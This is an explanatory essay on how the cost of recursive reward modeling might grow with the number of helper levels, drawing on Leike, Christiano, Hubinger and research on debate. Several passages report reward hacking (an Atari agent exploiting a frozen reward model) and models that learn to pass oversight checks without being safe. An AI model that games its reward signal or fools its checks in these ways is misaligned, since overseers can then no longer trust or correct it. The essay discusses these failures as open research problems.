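# The cost of training helper agents at each level of recursive reward modeling

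## What recursive reward modeling trains at each level

Recursive reward modeling is a method for training AI agents on work whose results people cannot judge well by themselves. A developer first trains helper agents to assist people in judging the main agent's output, for example by summarizing it or pointing out its flaws. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed the method at the AI company DeepMind in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, as a way to train agents that do what their users intend. They called it a research direction and did not promise that it would succeed.

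Each helper needs its own training and its own human feedback, so the method costs more than training the final agent alone. Nobody has settled how the extra cost changes as the chain of helpers grows longer. It could stay a fixed share of the total, rise in proportion to the number of helpers, or multiply. What a developer trains and pays for at each step explains why all three are possible.

### Learning from judgements

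Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and shifts its behavior toward actions that earned more reward. In an Atari game, the score can serve as the reward. Tasks like answering emails or running a business have no score, but the user has intentions and would recognize a good result.

Reward modeling turns that user's judgement into a reward. People judge some of the agent's results, often by comparing two and picking the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from these judgements to predict how good a person would find a result. The agent then trains by reinforcement learning on the reward model's predictions, so people need to judge only a fraction of what it does. OpenAI used this method, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to train InstructGPT, a version of its language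 model GPT-3 that follows instructions. Jan Leike, by then at OpenAI, writes in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* that this took about 50,000 human comparisons and about 300,000 episodes of training.

Judging, predicting and training all happen at the same time, and people have to keep judging for as long as the agent keeps learning, which affects the cost. Leike and colleagues reproduce results from an Atari experiment in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The reward it predicted kept rising while the agent's actual game score collapsed, because the agent had found loopholes in the reward model and there was no new human feedback to close them.

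### Adding helpers

All of this assumes that people can tell a good result from a bad one. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* says that finding all the flaws in a large codebase or a scientific paper is much harder for people to evaluate. Leike and colleagues add the examples of machine code, folded proteins, and the release of a new gene into an ecosystem, whose effects show up late.

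For such tasks, recursive reward modeling repeats the procedure. The developer first trains an agent, A1, with reward modeling on the judgements of unaided people. A1 then helps people judge a second agent, A2. In general, agent A(k−1) helps the user judge agent A(k), and the developer trains A(k)'s reward model on these assisted judgements. The help can include background information, summaries, interpretations of A(k)'s internals, or answers to sub-problems that the user has split off. Each round is a level, and the number of levels is the depth of the chain. The agent at the last level, called the top agent, does the task the developer originally wanted done.

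A(k−1) learns to help people evaluate what A(k) produces, which is a different job from A(k)'s own. Suppose A2 proposes a plan x, and A1 answers with the largest weakness y it can find in the plan. A2 succeeds if its plan passes whatever weakness A1 raises. In logic, this is ∃x∀y φ(x, y), meaning that there is a plan x that passes for every y. Leike and colleagues use this analogy to argue that each further level lets the agents solve harder problems, because it adds another "for every" or "there is" to the formula. Training the two agents takes two separate streams of human judgements. People judge whether y is a real weakness of x to train A1, and then judge x with y in mind to train A2.

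A related paper, *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026), also gives evidence that splitting up a task, solving the parts and evaluating the results each need their own training signal. Its agents hand parts of their tasks to further agents that run on the same model. The rewards come from programs, rubrics and language-model judges, so the finding is only indirect evidence about human feedback.

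Leike and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes fantasy novels. With plain reward modeling, someone would have to read each novel and assess its quality. If the agent needed as many comparisons as InstructGPT did, people would have up to 100,000 novels to read. A helper shortens the job by summarizing the plot, checking spelling and grammar, summarizing how the characters develop, and assessing the flow of the prose. Each task is simpler than writing a novel because it concerns one aspect of the book and requires much less text. Most educated people could do it. The developer also uses reward modeling to train the helper on these tasks.

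The novel-writing example would be harder in practice, because a person can't tell whether a plot summary is faithful without reading the novel. Another helper could summarize single chapters, and a person could check each summary against the text fairly quickly. The chain would then have a depth of 3, with a chapter summarizer, a plot summarizer and a novelist. The further a task is from anything people can judge unaided, the deeper the chain has to be and the more agents there are to train.

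### Why judging has to be easier than doing

The chain works only if each helper's job is easier than the job of the agent above it. Leike and colleagues assume that, for many tasks people want done, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the correct behavior. "Easier" can mean requiring less labor, less effort or fewer insights. It can also have a meaning loosely related to complexity theory, where some solutions are hard to find but quick to check. For example, finding a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once can take exponential time with known algorithms, but anyone can check a proposed trip by following it.

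Leike's 2024 talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains why the recursion depends on evaluation being easier than the agent's task. A helper that takes on part of the evaluation also has an easier job than the agent, which makes the helper easier to evaluate in turn, and so on down the chain until people can evaluate without help. If evaluation were not easier, the helper would be as hard to judge as the agent, and the developer would gain nothing by training it.

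*Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* cites the machine learning conference NeurIPS as evidence that evaluating work is easier than producing it. A paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours or more to write, while four reviews of three hours each take 12. Yet separate committees agreed on 77 percent of decisions to accept or reject. This is decent evidence that reviewers can judge a paper in far less time than it takes to write, though a good part of that agreement would occur by chance at a conference that rejects most submissions. The assumption also has counterexamples. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a squiggle is your signature. If reviewers may not run a piece of code, rewriting it could be easier than finding a flaw that somebody hid in it. Leike and colleagues concede that the assumption also fails for yes-or-no questions, where producing an answer takes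 one word, but argue that it holds once the user also wants an explanation.

Even if the helper's job is easier, as the assumption holds, training an agent to do it does not necessarily cost less. A person can summarize a novel in a tiny part of the time it takes to write one, but an agent that has to read whole novels and summarize them reliably may still need a model about as large as that of the agent that writes them.

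### The bill for one level

When a developer puts a helper A(k−1) below an agent A(k), these are the items it pays for:

- Human judgements of the helper's own work. In a project at OpenAI that Leike describes in his 2024 talk, people inserted bugs into ChatGPT's answers to coding tasks and documented them, so that a model could learn to point out flaws. That is a good deal of skilled labor before the helper has assisted anyone.
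- Human judgements of A(k), made with the helper's output at hand. They may go faster than unaided judgements, or slower, since there is more to read.
- Compute to train both agents and a reward model for each. The developer would have paid for A(k)'s own training in any case.
- Compute to run the helper at every judgement. The reward model keeps this down: in InstructGPT's proportions, the helper would run for 50,000 comparisons rather than for 300,000 episodes.
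- Calendar time. In the strict version of the recursion, A(k) has to wait until A(k−1) is ready.

Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* gives a rough idea of how long a single level without helpers takes. OpenAI collected prompts and demonstrations, fine-tuned the model on them, collected comparisons, trained reward models, ran reinforcement learning and had people evaluate the result, mostly one after the other. This took about nine months for GPT-3. Later, with data and code to reuse, it took about three. At that later pace, training five levels one after another would take 15 months. Leike and colleagues suspect that it makes more sense to train all the agents jointly, so that each learns on the kind of output it will meet. Joint training would also let the levels overlap in time.

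Delay should be listed separately from financial cost because money cannot always make up for lost time. In *Three kinds of competitiveness*, Kokotajlo (2020) distinguishes a system's cost from its arrival date. In one of his scenarios, AI improves explosively once it passes a threshold, and a project whose system is twice as capable at half the price still loses if the system arrives 100 days late.

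The overhead of a chain is everything it costs beyond training the top agent with a reward signal that came free, as a share of the latter:

overhead = (human judgements at all levels + reward models at all levels + training the helpers + running the helpers) ÷ training the top agent

The fraction cannot include calendar time. A chain of depth 1 has no helpers, but it still has an overhead because people judge the agent. The nearest real figure is Leike's "pretty rough" guess that developing InstructGPT cost 5 to 20 percent as much as developing GPT-3. That ratio isn't quite the same, since its numerator includes researchers' time and the reinforcement learning itself, and its denominator is the cost of developing the underlying language model.

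A related term is the alignment tax, the extra cost of an aligned system relative to an unaligned alternative. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* includes developer time, compute and lost performance in this cost, as well as money. Leike divides it into performance taxes (the aligned model does worse at something), development taxes (labor, compute, researchers) and time-to-deployment taxes. Helpers add mainly to the development and time-to-deployment taxes. The tax has a different baseline from the overhead, because the unaligned alternative also needs a reward signal and may pay for it.

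Whether a developer can bear these costs is a question of training competitiveness, which Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, defines as whether a team with a reasonable lead could use a training method without losing that lead. For recursive reward modeling, he writes that this depends on how efficiently reward modeling can train a general model for a whole collection of poorly defined tasks, rather than for just one, as in plain reward modeling. He sees an advantage in people giving feedback without ever having to demonstrate the task. He gives no numerical estimates.

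Leike and colleagues set a stricter standard than Hubinger's. They want alignment to be "economical", meaning that training aligned agents should have no drawback in cost or performance compared with other ways of training agents, because any drawback is an incentive to build unaligned ones. On a literal reading, a 25 percent overhead fails this standard unless competitors have a similar overhead. It could still meet Hubinger's if the leading team is far enough ahead.

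### Three ways the overhead could grow

The table uses invented numbers. It starts from an overhead of 25 percent at depth 1 and lets it develop in three different ways.

| Depth of the chain | Constant | Proportional to depth | Doubling per level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 25% | 75% | 100% |
| 5 | 25% | 125% | 400% |

In the constant case, further levels either add almost nothing to the cost, perhaps because one model can serve at all of them, or save as much on judging as they add elsewhere. In the proportional case, each level adds another 25 percent of the top agent's training cost. In the doubling case, each level doubles the overhead of the whole chain, as might happen if each helper's mistakes made the next level more expensive to train. At depth 5, the developer pays 1.25, 2.25 or 5 times the cost of training the top agent alone, respectively.

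The columns are identical at depth 1. InstructGPT was a chain of depth 1, so Leike's guess of 5 to 20 percent, even if accurate, fits every column equally well.

How much the difference matters depends on what the top agent is for. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike thinks even a 10 percent performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can switch easily. He is much less concerned about the tax on AI systems that do alignment research inside a company. If that research would cost 1 percent of a new system's development budget, a 1,000 percent tax would raise it to 11 percent. By the same arithmetic, the worst figure in the table would raise it to 5 percent.

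## The case that the overhead stays a constant factor

In 2020 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a numerical target for the overhead of methods like recursive reward modeling. He had developed iterated amplification, in which a person works with copies of the current model to answer questions that neither could answer alone. A new model then learns to give those answers directly and replaces the old one, and the cycle repeats. Leike and colleagues describe recursive reward modeling as a form of iterated amplification in which the new model learns through reward modeling.

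Kokotajlo's post on competitiveness rated iterated amplification as not cost-competitive. Christiano wrote in the comments that the method aims to keep its overhead within about 10 percent. He usually treats cost and performance as one measure, because a developer can trade one for the other. His 10 percent therefore has to cover any loss of ability as well as extra spending, which makes it a stricter target than 10 percent on spending alone.

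He described two situations in which the overhead would be small. In one, building and running the reward function takes little compute compared with training the model. In recursive reward modeling, the reward function has to include the helpers, since they help to produce the reward. In the other situation, the agent needs a reward on only a minority of its episodes, because most of what it has to learn is how to act on its environment. For example, an agent that learns to use accounting software can find out what the menus do without anyone judging its work. The developer can then use a reward function that takes somewhat more compute to run.

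Christiano called it "a big open question" whether this is possible. The exchange ends with the remark that the best implementation at the time would be neither competitive nor aligned at scale. So the 10 percent is a design goal that no measurement supports, and the case for a constant overhead needs reasons why the goal is reachable for a chain of any depth.

### Helpers that cost less than the agents they judge

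Neither Christiano nor Leike and colleagues give a formula for the cost of the chain, but a simple one follows from a single assumption. Suppose training the top agent costs C, and training each helper costs a fraction r of what it costs to train the agent directly above it. The first helper down then costs rC, the next r²C, and so on. If r is below 1, the whole chain costs at most

C + rC + r²C + r³C + … = C ÷ (1 − r)

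however many levels it has. This is a geometric sum, and the table shows what the helpers add to the cost of training the top agent for different values of r.

| Cost of each helper, relative to the agent above it | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 5 | Any depth, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 94% | 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 144% | 236% | 400% |
| 100% | 100% | 200% | 400% | no ceiling |

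Leike and colleagues compare recursive reward modeling to a company in which each manager only has to evaluate their own reports, and the overhead adds up the same way in a company. If 10,000 workers need one manager for every ten people, and the managers need managers at the same ratio, the company employs 1,000 + 100 + 10 + 1 = 1,111 managers, or about 11 percent of the number of workers. A company ten times the size would need one more layer of managers, but the percentage would stay about the same.

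A constant factor can still be large. At r = 0.8, the overhead is capped at four times the cost of the top agent. Keeping the overhead from helpers alone within Christiano's 10 percent requires r to be at most 1/11, or about 9 percent. At r = 1, every helper costs as much as the top agent, so the overhead grows in proportion to the number of helpers.

If training costs were proportional to hours of human labor, r would be about 0.01 for a NeurIPS paper, which takes 12 hours to review and 1,000 hours to write. That is well below 1/11. But a task that takes a person little time can still require a large model, so 0.01 is better read as the most favorable case than as an estimate.

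The overhead also depends on the number of helpers. The helper in the fantasy novel example has four jobs. If the developer trains a separate helper for each job and each costs 5 percent as much as the novelist, r is 0.2 and the ceiling on the overhead is 25 percent, provided each helper needs four cheaper helpers of its own. At 25 percent each, r is 1 and there is no ceiling. Using a single model for all four jobs, or for all levels, would lower r considerably, if such a model works.

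The overhead also stays a constant factor only if every cost shrinks at each level down the chain. If each level instead needs a batch of human judgements costing 1 percent of the top agent's training, those batches add 5 percent over five levels and 10 percent over ten. This cost grows in proportion to depth, though a developer with a chain of depth 3 would hardly notice it. Leike and colleagues expect people to do a shrinking share of the evaluation as the chain gets deeper, but a smaller share of a growing workload can still take the same number of hours.

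### Judging a minority of the episodes

Besides training the helpers, the developer pays to run them and to employ the people they assist. If people judge a fraction f of the top agent's episodes, and each judgement costs as much as c episodes of training, judging adds a fraction f × c to the cost of training the agent. For example, if people judge 5 percent of episodes and each judgement costs as much as two episodes, judging adds 10 percent.

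The reward model makes a small f possible because it scores the remaining episodes. Leike and colleagues regard this as one of the main advantages of reward modeling, since reinforcement learning often needs more attempts than anyone could judge, up to weeks of real-time play for an Atari game. At InstructGPT's ratio of 50,000 comparisons to 300,000 episodes, f is about 17 percent. If judging is to add no more than 10 percent, a comparison could then use at most 0.6 times the resources of an episode. If the agent trained for 3 million episodes on the same number of comparisons, f would fall to 1.7 percent and a comparison could use up to six times the resources of an episode.

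A developer can't keep training an agent on the same judgements indefinitely, though. The Atari agent that trained against a frozen reward model found loopholes in it, and longer training gives an agent more time to find them. In the favorable case, the number of judgements needed grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

The cost of a judgement also includes the person's pay, which can easily exceed the cost of compute. Suppose an episode uses 10 cents of compute and judging it takes $5 of an expert's time. Then c is at least 50, and people could judge at most one episode in 500 without adding more than 10 percent to the cost of the episodes. If an agent instead works on a task for hours and uses $50 of compute per episode, the same $5 makes c about 0.1, plus the cost of running the helper. The case for a constant factor is therefore stronger when episodes are long and expensive, as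 long as the helper keeps the expert's time at $5 while the work gets longer.

If every agent in the chain has the same f and c, the two formulas combine to give a total of at most C × (1 + fc) ÷ (1 − r). With r at 5 percent and fc at 5 percent, the overhead is at most about 10.5 percent at any depth. Christiano's goal therefore allows helpers that cost about a twentieth as much as the agents above them and judgements that add another twentieth, but no loss of performance.

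### Why one judgement doesn't reopen the whole tree

The combined formula only works if c stays the same as the chain gets deeper. It might seem at first that c would grow, because if judging the top agent requires help, and checking that help requires more help, every judgement would require a tree of further judgements.

Suppose a person judges a novel by splitting the question into four simpler ones, then splitting each of those into four, and so on for four rounds. One novel then takes 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 340 evaluations, and 50,000 judgements take 17 million. Each additional round roughly multiplies the work by four, so no developer could keep the overhead of such a chain within a constant factor.

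Recursive reward modeling avoids this through amortization. The developer trains a helper once, and from then on it answers its question directly instead of working through the questions below it. Judging a novel then takes four answers from the helpers just below the novelist, so 50,000 judgements take 200,000 answers. Those helpers learned earlier, from judgements that needed answers only from the level directly below them. The work of training therefore adds up over the levels, while the work for each judgement stays about the same.

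AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, works on the same principle and shows that it can be very effective. The program uses its neural network to search several moves ahead, which gives it a better idea of the best move than the network's first guess. It then trains the network to predict the result of that search. The next search starts from the improved network's guesses, so the program benefits from earlier searches without repeating them. However, helpers that summarize novels have no equivalent to the rules of Go, which determine the winner without error or extra work.

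Amortization also gives up some accuracy. A large enough tree of people could in principle play perfect chess by dividing every possible continuation among its members. A trained model has limited size, so it can only approximate the tree's answers. The overhead stays a constant factor only if the approximation is good enough that people rarely have to reopen the tree to check. In the novel example, each reopened answer leads to four simpler ones. If people reopen one answer in ten at every level, each level adds 0.4 times the work of the level above, and an answer takes at most about 1.7 helper calls on average, however deep the chain. If they have to reopen one in four, each level adds as much work as the level above, and the number of calls grows with depth again.

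### Last year's model as a helper

A developer doesn't always have to train new helpers for the lower levels, because it can sometimes reuse earlier models. A company that releases a new model every year has already paid for last year's. If that model can help people judge this year's model, which then helps with next year's, each generation adds one level to the chain and the company pays only for that level. The chain could become very deep without raising the overhead of any one generation. Reuse would also avoid much of the delay, because the helper exists before the new agent starts training.

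Running the old model should also become cheaper. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. In its example, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens (short pieces of text) in April 2025 to score about 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score. GPT-5.2 costs more per token, so the total cost fell about threefold over those eight months. That is about fivefold a year, at the low end of Epoch AI's range.

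The savings come from better hardware, more efficient software, shorter reasoning, and distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. If running the helper makes a judgement cost as much as two episodes this year, the same judgement might cost 0.4 episodes next year at the fivefold rate. With 5 percent of episodes judged, judging would then add 2 percent to the cost of the episodes, down from 10 percent. This assumes that an episode costs as much with the new top agent as with the old one, which is reasonable at the frontier because harder tasks tend to need longer outputs. But an agent of fixed ability would get cheaper along with its helper, so the cost of a judgement relative to an episode would barely change.

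How far this price decline carries over to helpers depends on how robust they need to be. Epoch AI cautions that heavily distilled models seem more brittle, and that part of the measured trend may come from benchmarks on which such models do unusually well. Brittleness is a bigger problem in a helper than in most products, because the agent above it is rewarded for any output whose flaws the helper misses. The decline may also slow, since models below a certain size may lack general abilities no matter how well they are distilled.

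Last year's model also needs further training, and people to judge its evaluations, because it was trained for its own tasks and evaluating a stronger agent is a different one. Reusing the model saves the developer most of the cost of building it but little of the cost of teaching it to help. The helper must be good enough to evaluate this year's agent. If every new agent needs a helper of nearly its own ability, the falling price of a fixed level of ability will save little.

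### How few human judgements can be enough

The most precise support for a constant overhead comes from a related method, debate, in which two AI models argue over an answer and a person decides who is right. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves that under certain conditions the number of human judgements per debate does not grow with the size of the task.

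They model a task as a computation of T steps, some of which are requests for a human judgement. Their example is a legal contract in which every passage has to be right, since a misplaced comma can cost millions. Having an expert read an entire contract for each training label would be far too expensive. In the debate protocol, model A writes out all its steps, model B points to one step that it claims is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. An honest B can find a mistake if A has made one, and if A has made none, any step B picks will pass the check.

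This version depends on cross-examination, in which the judge can question separate copies of the models that can't coordinate their answers. In a version without it, A gives the state of the computation at its midpoint, B picks the half it thinks contains the error, and they repeat this until one step is left, which takes about 20 rounds for a million steps. Both versions need a constant number of human judgements, but the honest models' computing time is on the order of T log T, so it can grow slightly faster than the task.

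People don't always agree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also treat human judgement as a matter of probability. In one of their examples, model A reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, and has to leave out studies with clear flaws. A excludes a study and estimates that three quarters of people would call it flawed. If model B objects, the question goes to human raters, and A wins if the share who call the study flawed is close enough to three quarters.

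The number of judgements the protocol needs depends on K, which measures how sensitive the final answer is to the judgements along the way. If each judgement's probability shifts by at most one percentage point, the final answer's probability shifts by less than K points. The protocol needs on the order of K² judgements, whatever the task's length T. If K is small and fixed, that number is constant. In the worst case, K grows as fast as T, and the protocol needs more judgements than checking every step would. It saves effort only if K grows more slowly than the square root of T.

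Even a constant overhead can be huge. With K = 1, the published protocol's formula gives about 20 million human judgements for the one disputed step. The researchers' computer-checked version of the proof has different constants, and developers would surely accept less certainty in a practical system. Still, they could not use this theorem to set a budget.

The theorem also has demanding assumptions. A person with enough time must be able to verify the full written argument, so the theorem doesn't cover work for which no such argument exists. The models must predict human judgements very accurately, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that this may overestimate the models' abilities. The theorem allows for random disagreement among judges, but not for mistakes they consistently make on certain questions. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) adds that debate assumes two equally able models, one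 of them truthful, and proposes proofs that need only one model.

Debate also has to deal with obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments with a flaw that an honest opponent can't find in a reasonable time. The 2023 theorem avoids them by covering only tasks that an honest model can work through with moderate computing time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) drops that limit and shows that, for a computation that a circuit of a million logic gates can carry out, the judge needs to read only about 23 bits of the debate and its input. But the result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so it doesn't establish what building them would cost.

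That cost is the main reason the debate results don't carry over directly to recursive reward modeling. The results count the human judgements within one debate, but the developer of a chain must also train every helper and collect judgements over as many episodes as the training takes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that training can scale to complex tasks because the models draw on their existing knowledge of human judgement, and only the judge has to ask real people. Their theorem guarantees that an honest strategy can win with a bounded amount of work per debate, but it doesn't bound the number of debates a model needs to learn that strategy.

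A person judging in recursive reward modeling may also have to weigh a whole novel or business plan, with summaries and background information at hand, and can't settle the matter by checking a single step. The closest equivalent to such a check is a helper that learns to point out the largest flaw in an agent's output. If a person can confirm that flaw without reading the rest, judging a long work need not take more human time than judging a short one, as a constant c requires. However, a person can't confirm a pacing problem spread over 300 pages of a novel this way.

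## The case that the overhead compounds with each level

The overhead stays constant only if each level of helpers costs less in total than the level above it. One small helper easily meets that condition, but an agent may need several helpers, each may need retraining while the agent learns, and people have to check each one before they rely on it. The overhead compounds if the number of training runs rises faster from level to level than the cost of each run falls.

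Most of this argument comes from Leike et al. and Hubinger. Neither calculates the total overhead across levels, so the totals below use invented rates.

### Helpers that need helpers

Leike and colleagues give their novelist's helper four jobs. Suppose that each job is a separate role, which a model has to learn from its own set of human judgements, and that judging the work in each role takes four more roles. The second assumption isn't in their paper. Three levels of helpers then contain 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 roles. Amortization means the developer doesn't have to repeat the training for every novel, but some model still has to learn each role once.

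Hubinger gets a similar tree when he asks what recursive reward modeling would converge to with perfect training. His tree alternates between people and models, and each model is the end result of its own round of reward modeling. But he also treats all the agents as a single agent at different points in its training. So the tree is good evidence that there is a lot to learn, but much weaker evidence that a developer has to pay to train each part separately.

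Four roles per agent may be too few. Leike and colleagues warn that the list of things to assess has to be exhaustive, because the agent might take any neglected aspect in an arbitrary direction. If no helper checks for plagiarism, for example, the novelist could copy its best chapters from other books. They suggest having one agent propose how to split up the evaluation and another point out what the proposal omits. That would make six roles per agent, so three levels would contain 6 + 36 + 216 = 258 helpers.

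Growth like this can be hard to notice at first. Suppose each role takes 5,000 judgements at $5 each, each agent has four roles, and the top agent costs $100 million to train. Three levels of helpers contain 84 roles, and their judgements cost $2.1 million, about 2 percent of the cost of the top agent. Six levels contain 5,460 roles, and their judgements cost about $137 million, more than the top agent itself. A developer who sees that helpers cost almost nothing in a short chain could badly underestimate their cost in a longer one.

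The obvious reply is that some checks need no helper agent and others can share one. Most people can check spelling unaided, and a model that summarizes chapters can help judge both the plot summary and the account of the characters. The table shows how much difference this makes.

| Levels of helpers | Roles if each needs four new ones | Roles if each needs two new ones | Roles if each level shares four |
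|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| 3 | 84 | 28 | 12 |
| 6 | 5,460 | 252 | 24 |

The number of roles compounds only if each existing role adds more than one new role on average. If the average is one, the number grows in proportion to depth. If it is one half, four roles at the first level lead to fewer than eight in total, however long the chain. For a novel, an average below one seems quite plausible, because the jobs near the bottom are simple and similar. The average may be higher for a scientific paper, since checking its statistics and checking its chemistry require different knowledge. Leike and colleagues also suggest that all the agents could share parameters, which would mean much less training for each extra role if one model can learn them all.

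More roles could also lower the quality of the result. Hubinger points out that if the models in the tree value the final output differently, they could compete for control of it, which would harm both alignment and performance. Under Christiano's 10 percent target, the lost performance would count as overhead.

### Helpers that go out of date

So far each role has needed training only once. But the agent above keeps learning, so its outputs drift away from the ones the helper learned to judge. Leike and colleagues call this distributional shift and note that machine learning models typically make meaningful predictions only on the kind of input they were trained on.

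Ibarz and colleagues' 2018 Atari experiment with a frozen reward model shows how bad this can get. They used the reward model from their best training run, so an unlucky choice of model doesn't explain the failure. The size of the problem probably varies by task. Across nine games, the learned reward tracked the real score well in some, such as Beamrider and Q*bert, and poorly in others, such as Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge.

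That experiment froze a reward model, though, and had no helpers. The result extends to helpers only if the agent also learns to produce whatever flaws an outdated helper misses. This seems likely to follow from how the method works, but a developer can't use results from 2018 game-playing agents to estimate how often a helper based on a language model would need refreshing.

People have to keep judging while the agent trains. Leike and colleagues want the agent to help decide when it needs feedback, for example by reporting how uncertain it is, because otherwise timely feedback "could be prohibitively expensive". They are discussing a single agent and its reward model, but in a chain of agents the same expense could recur at every level.

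Suppose a chain has depth 4 and the developer has to refresh each helper three times while the agent above it trains. While the top agent, A4, trains, A3 needs three refreshes. Each refresh changes what A3 produces, so A2 needs three refreshes for each of A3's, or nine. A1 then needs 27. That makes 39 refreshes, in addition to the first training of every helper.

With three refreshes per training run, each level further down the chain adds more cost than the one above it only if a refresh costs more than a third of the run it supports. If each refresh costs a tenth of that run, A3's three refreshes add 30 percent to the cost of the top agent, A2's nine add 9 percent, and A1's 27 add 2.7 percent. The total overhead stays below 43 percent at any depth. If each refresh costs half as much as the run it supports, the three levels add 150, 225 and 338 percent, and a longer chain would cost far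 more.

Having several helpers per agent lowers that threshold. With four helpers per agent and three refreshes per helper, every training run requires 12 runs at the level below. The overhead then compounds unless a refresh costs less than a twelfth of the run it supports. Even at a twentieth, refreshes across all levels could add as much as 150 percent to the cost of the top agent. This is a serious difficulty for the constant-factor case, because a helper that costs 5 percent as much as the agent above it looks cheap if the developer trains it only once.

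However, the figure of 27 pessimistically assumes that a brief refresh makes the level below as outdated as a full training run would. A refresh should change a helper much less than its original training did. If each refresh requires only one refresh at the level below, A3, A2 and A1 need three each, and the total number of refreshes grows in proportion to depth.

Joint training, which Leike and colleagues prefer, could avoid the nesting. Suppose the developer trains the whole chain in ten rounds and updates every helper once per round. Three helpers then need 30 updates, and a fourth adds ten. Joint training may need more rounds, or more resources per round, because each helper is learning to judge an agent that keeps changing, with assistance from a helper that is changing too. Hubinger raises a related concern about a different proposal, which trains a reinforcement learning agent alongside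 a model that learns to predict it. He writes that training both could make the proposal significantly less competitive, especially if the second model has trouble predicting the first. Still, a developer facing 27 refreshes would have good reason to try joint training first, so the figure is better read as a warning about strictly sequential training than as a forecast.

### Checks before anyone relies on a helper

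Leike and colleagues say that people should leave more of the evaluation to automated systems once they trust those systems to do it competently. Earning that trust takes further training, testing and human attention at every level.

Hubinger combines recursive reward modeling with relaxed adversarial training, in which an overseer (a person assisted by a model) estimates how likely the system is to behave deceptively or catastrophically. Training then pushes that estimate down for both the agent and its reward model. For a related amplification method, he writes that relaxed adversarial training "could require significantly more total oversight bandwidth" than inspecting the model only from time to time. But it also trains the model to pass the check, which could make it less likely to fail.

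Refreshing helpers can also multiply the number of occasional inspections. In Hubinger's version for the related method, the overseer inspects the model whenever the target it learns to imitate changes. If a developer applied a similar rule to every refreshed helper, the chain with 39 refreshes would need 39 more inspections.

A developer may also have to retrain a model that fails a check. If a model at any level has an even chance of passing, and the developer retrains only the level that failed, a chain of depth 4 takes eight training runs on average. But a failure may cast doubt on the helpers that people used to train the failed model. If the developer starts again from the bottom after each failure, the average rises to 30 runs, which is also the average number of coin tosses needed to get four heads in a row. With a 90 percent chance of passing, the averages are only 4.4 and 5.2 runs.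 More oversight could therefore save money if it raises the pass rate enough, a point Hubinger makes in favor of relaxed adversarial training.

The model could learn to pass the check without being safe. Hubinger calls this overfitting the oversight signal, and it could leave the developer with models whose internals are harder to inspect. A high pass rate would then not mean that the overhead had fallen.

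Leike and colleagues discuss a form of adversarial training aimed at the reward model. The developer trains agents to search for the model's weaknesses, and people review the failures these agents find and add them to the feedback data. Leike and colleagues warn that even if this works, it "might push the data requirements beyond affordable limits", but they don't estimate how much data it would take.

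Another of their safety measures could require a new chain of agents. The developer can block certain actions outright instead of just giving them a low reward. People then have to understand which actions could lead to an unacceptable outcome, and Leike and colleagues say they may need help from other agents, which the developer could also train by recursive reward modeling. Suppose the check on every agent above level 1 needs a separate chain as large as the one that trains its helper. The total number of agents would then be 1, 3, 7 and 15 at depths 1 to 4, instead of 1, 2, 3 and 4. This is the clearest route to a doubling with each level, but it assumes the developer uses separate agents for assistance and for safety checks, and a helper that can find flaws in a plan should be able to do some of both.

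### Waiting for the level below

Training the levels one after another causes a delay proportional to depth, which is about a year for a chain of depth 4 at OpenAI's later pace. Nested refreshes add another nine months if each of the 39 holds up the top agent for a week.

Joint training would shorten the wait, but checks limit how far the levels can overlap. If people may not rely on a helper until it passes its check, they can't use it to judge the next agent before then. A developer could let them use it provisionally and discard the judgements if the check fails, which saves time but risks wasting money. The more often checks fail, the closer joint training comes to training the levels strictly in sequence.

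### What critics of amplification have argued

Since at least 2018, critics have disputed that amplification methods are competitive, mostly for reasons other than the number of levels. The most pessimistic figures come from the comments on Christiano's *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2019). A commenter called Ofer supposed that OpenAI, working as fast as possible on $10 million a year, could build an AI with general abilities in X years. He then estimated how long it would take to build an aligned version by iterated amplification.

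| Time needed, compared with the unrestricted system | Ofer's probability that it would take no longer |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 3% |
| 2 times | 5% |
| 10 times | 30% |
| 100 times | 60% |

Since the annual budget is fixed, taking ten times as many years also costs ten times as much. Ofer therefore estimated about a 3 percent chance that the overhead would be within Christiano's 10 percent target, and a 40 percent chance that it would be more than a hundredfold.

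Ofer's numbers are one commenter's intuition, though, and his reasoning has little to do with depth. Each cycle of amplification ends with a learning step that people must be able to trust is safe. Ofer expected the best unrestricted learning methods to outperform the best trusted ones by a wide margin, which would make even a single cycle uncompetitive. He called this his prior and said he knew of no strong evidence either way. He also assumed that amplification's learning step uses supervised learning, in which a model learns from example answers. Recursive reward modeling uses reinforcement learning instead.

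Wei Dai, another commenter, similarly thought that someone who optimizes for efficiency alone will probably get more of it than someone who optimizes for both efficiency and safety. That is a good reason to expect some overhead, but it supports a constant overhead as much as a compounding one.

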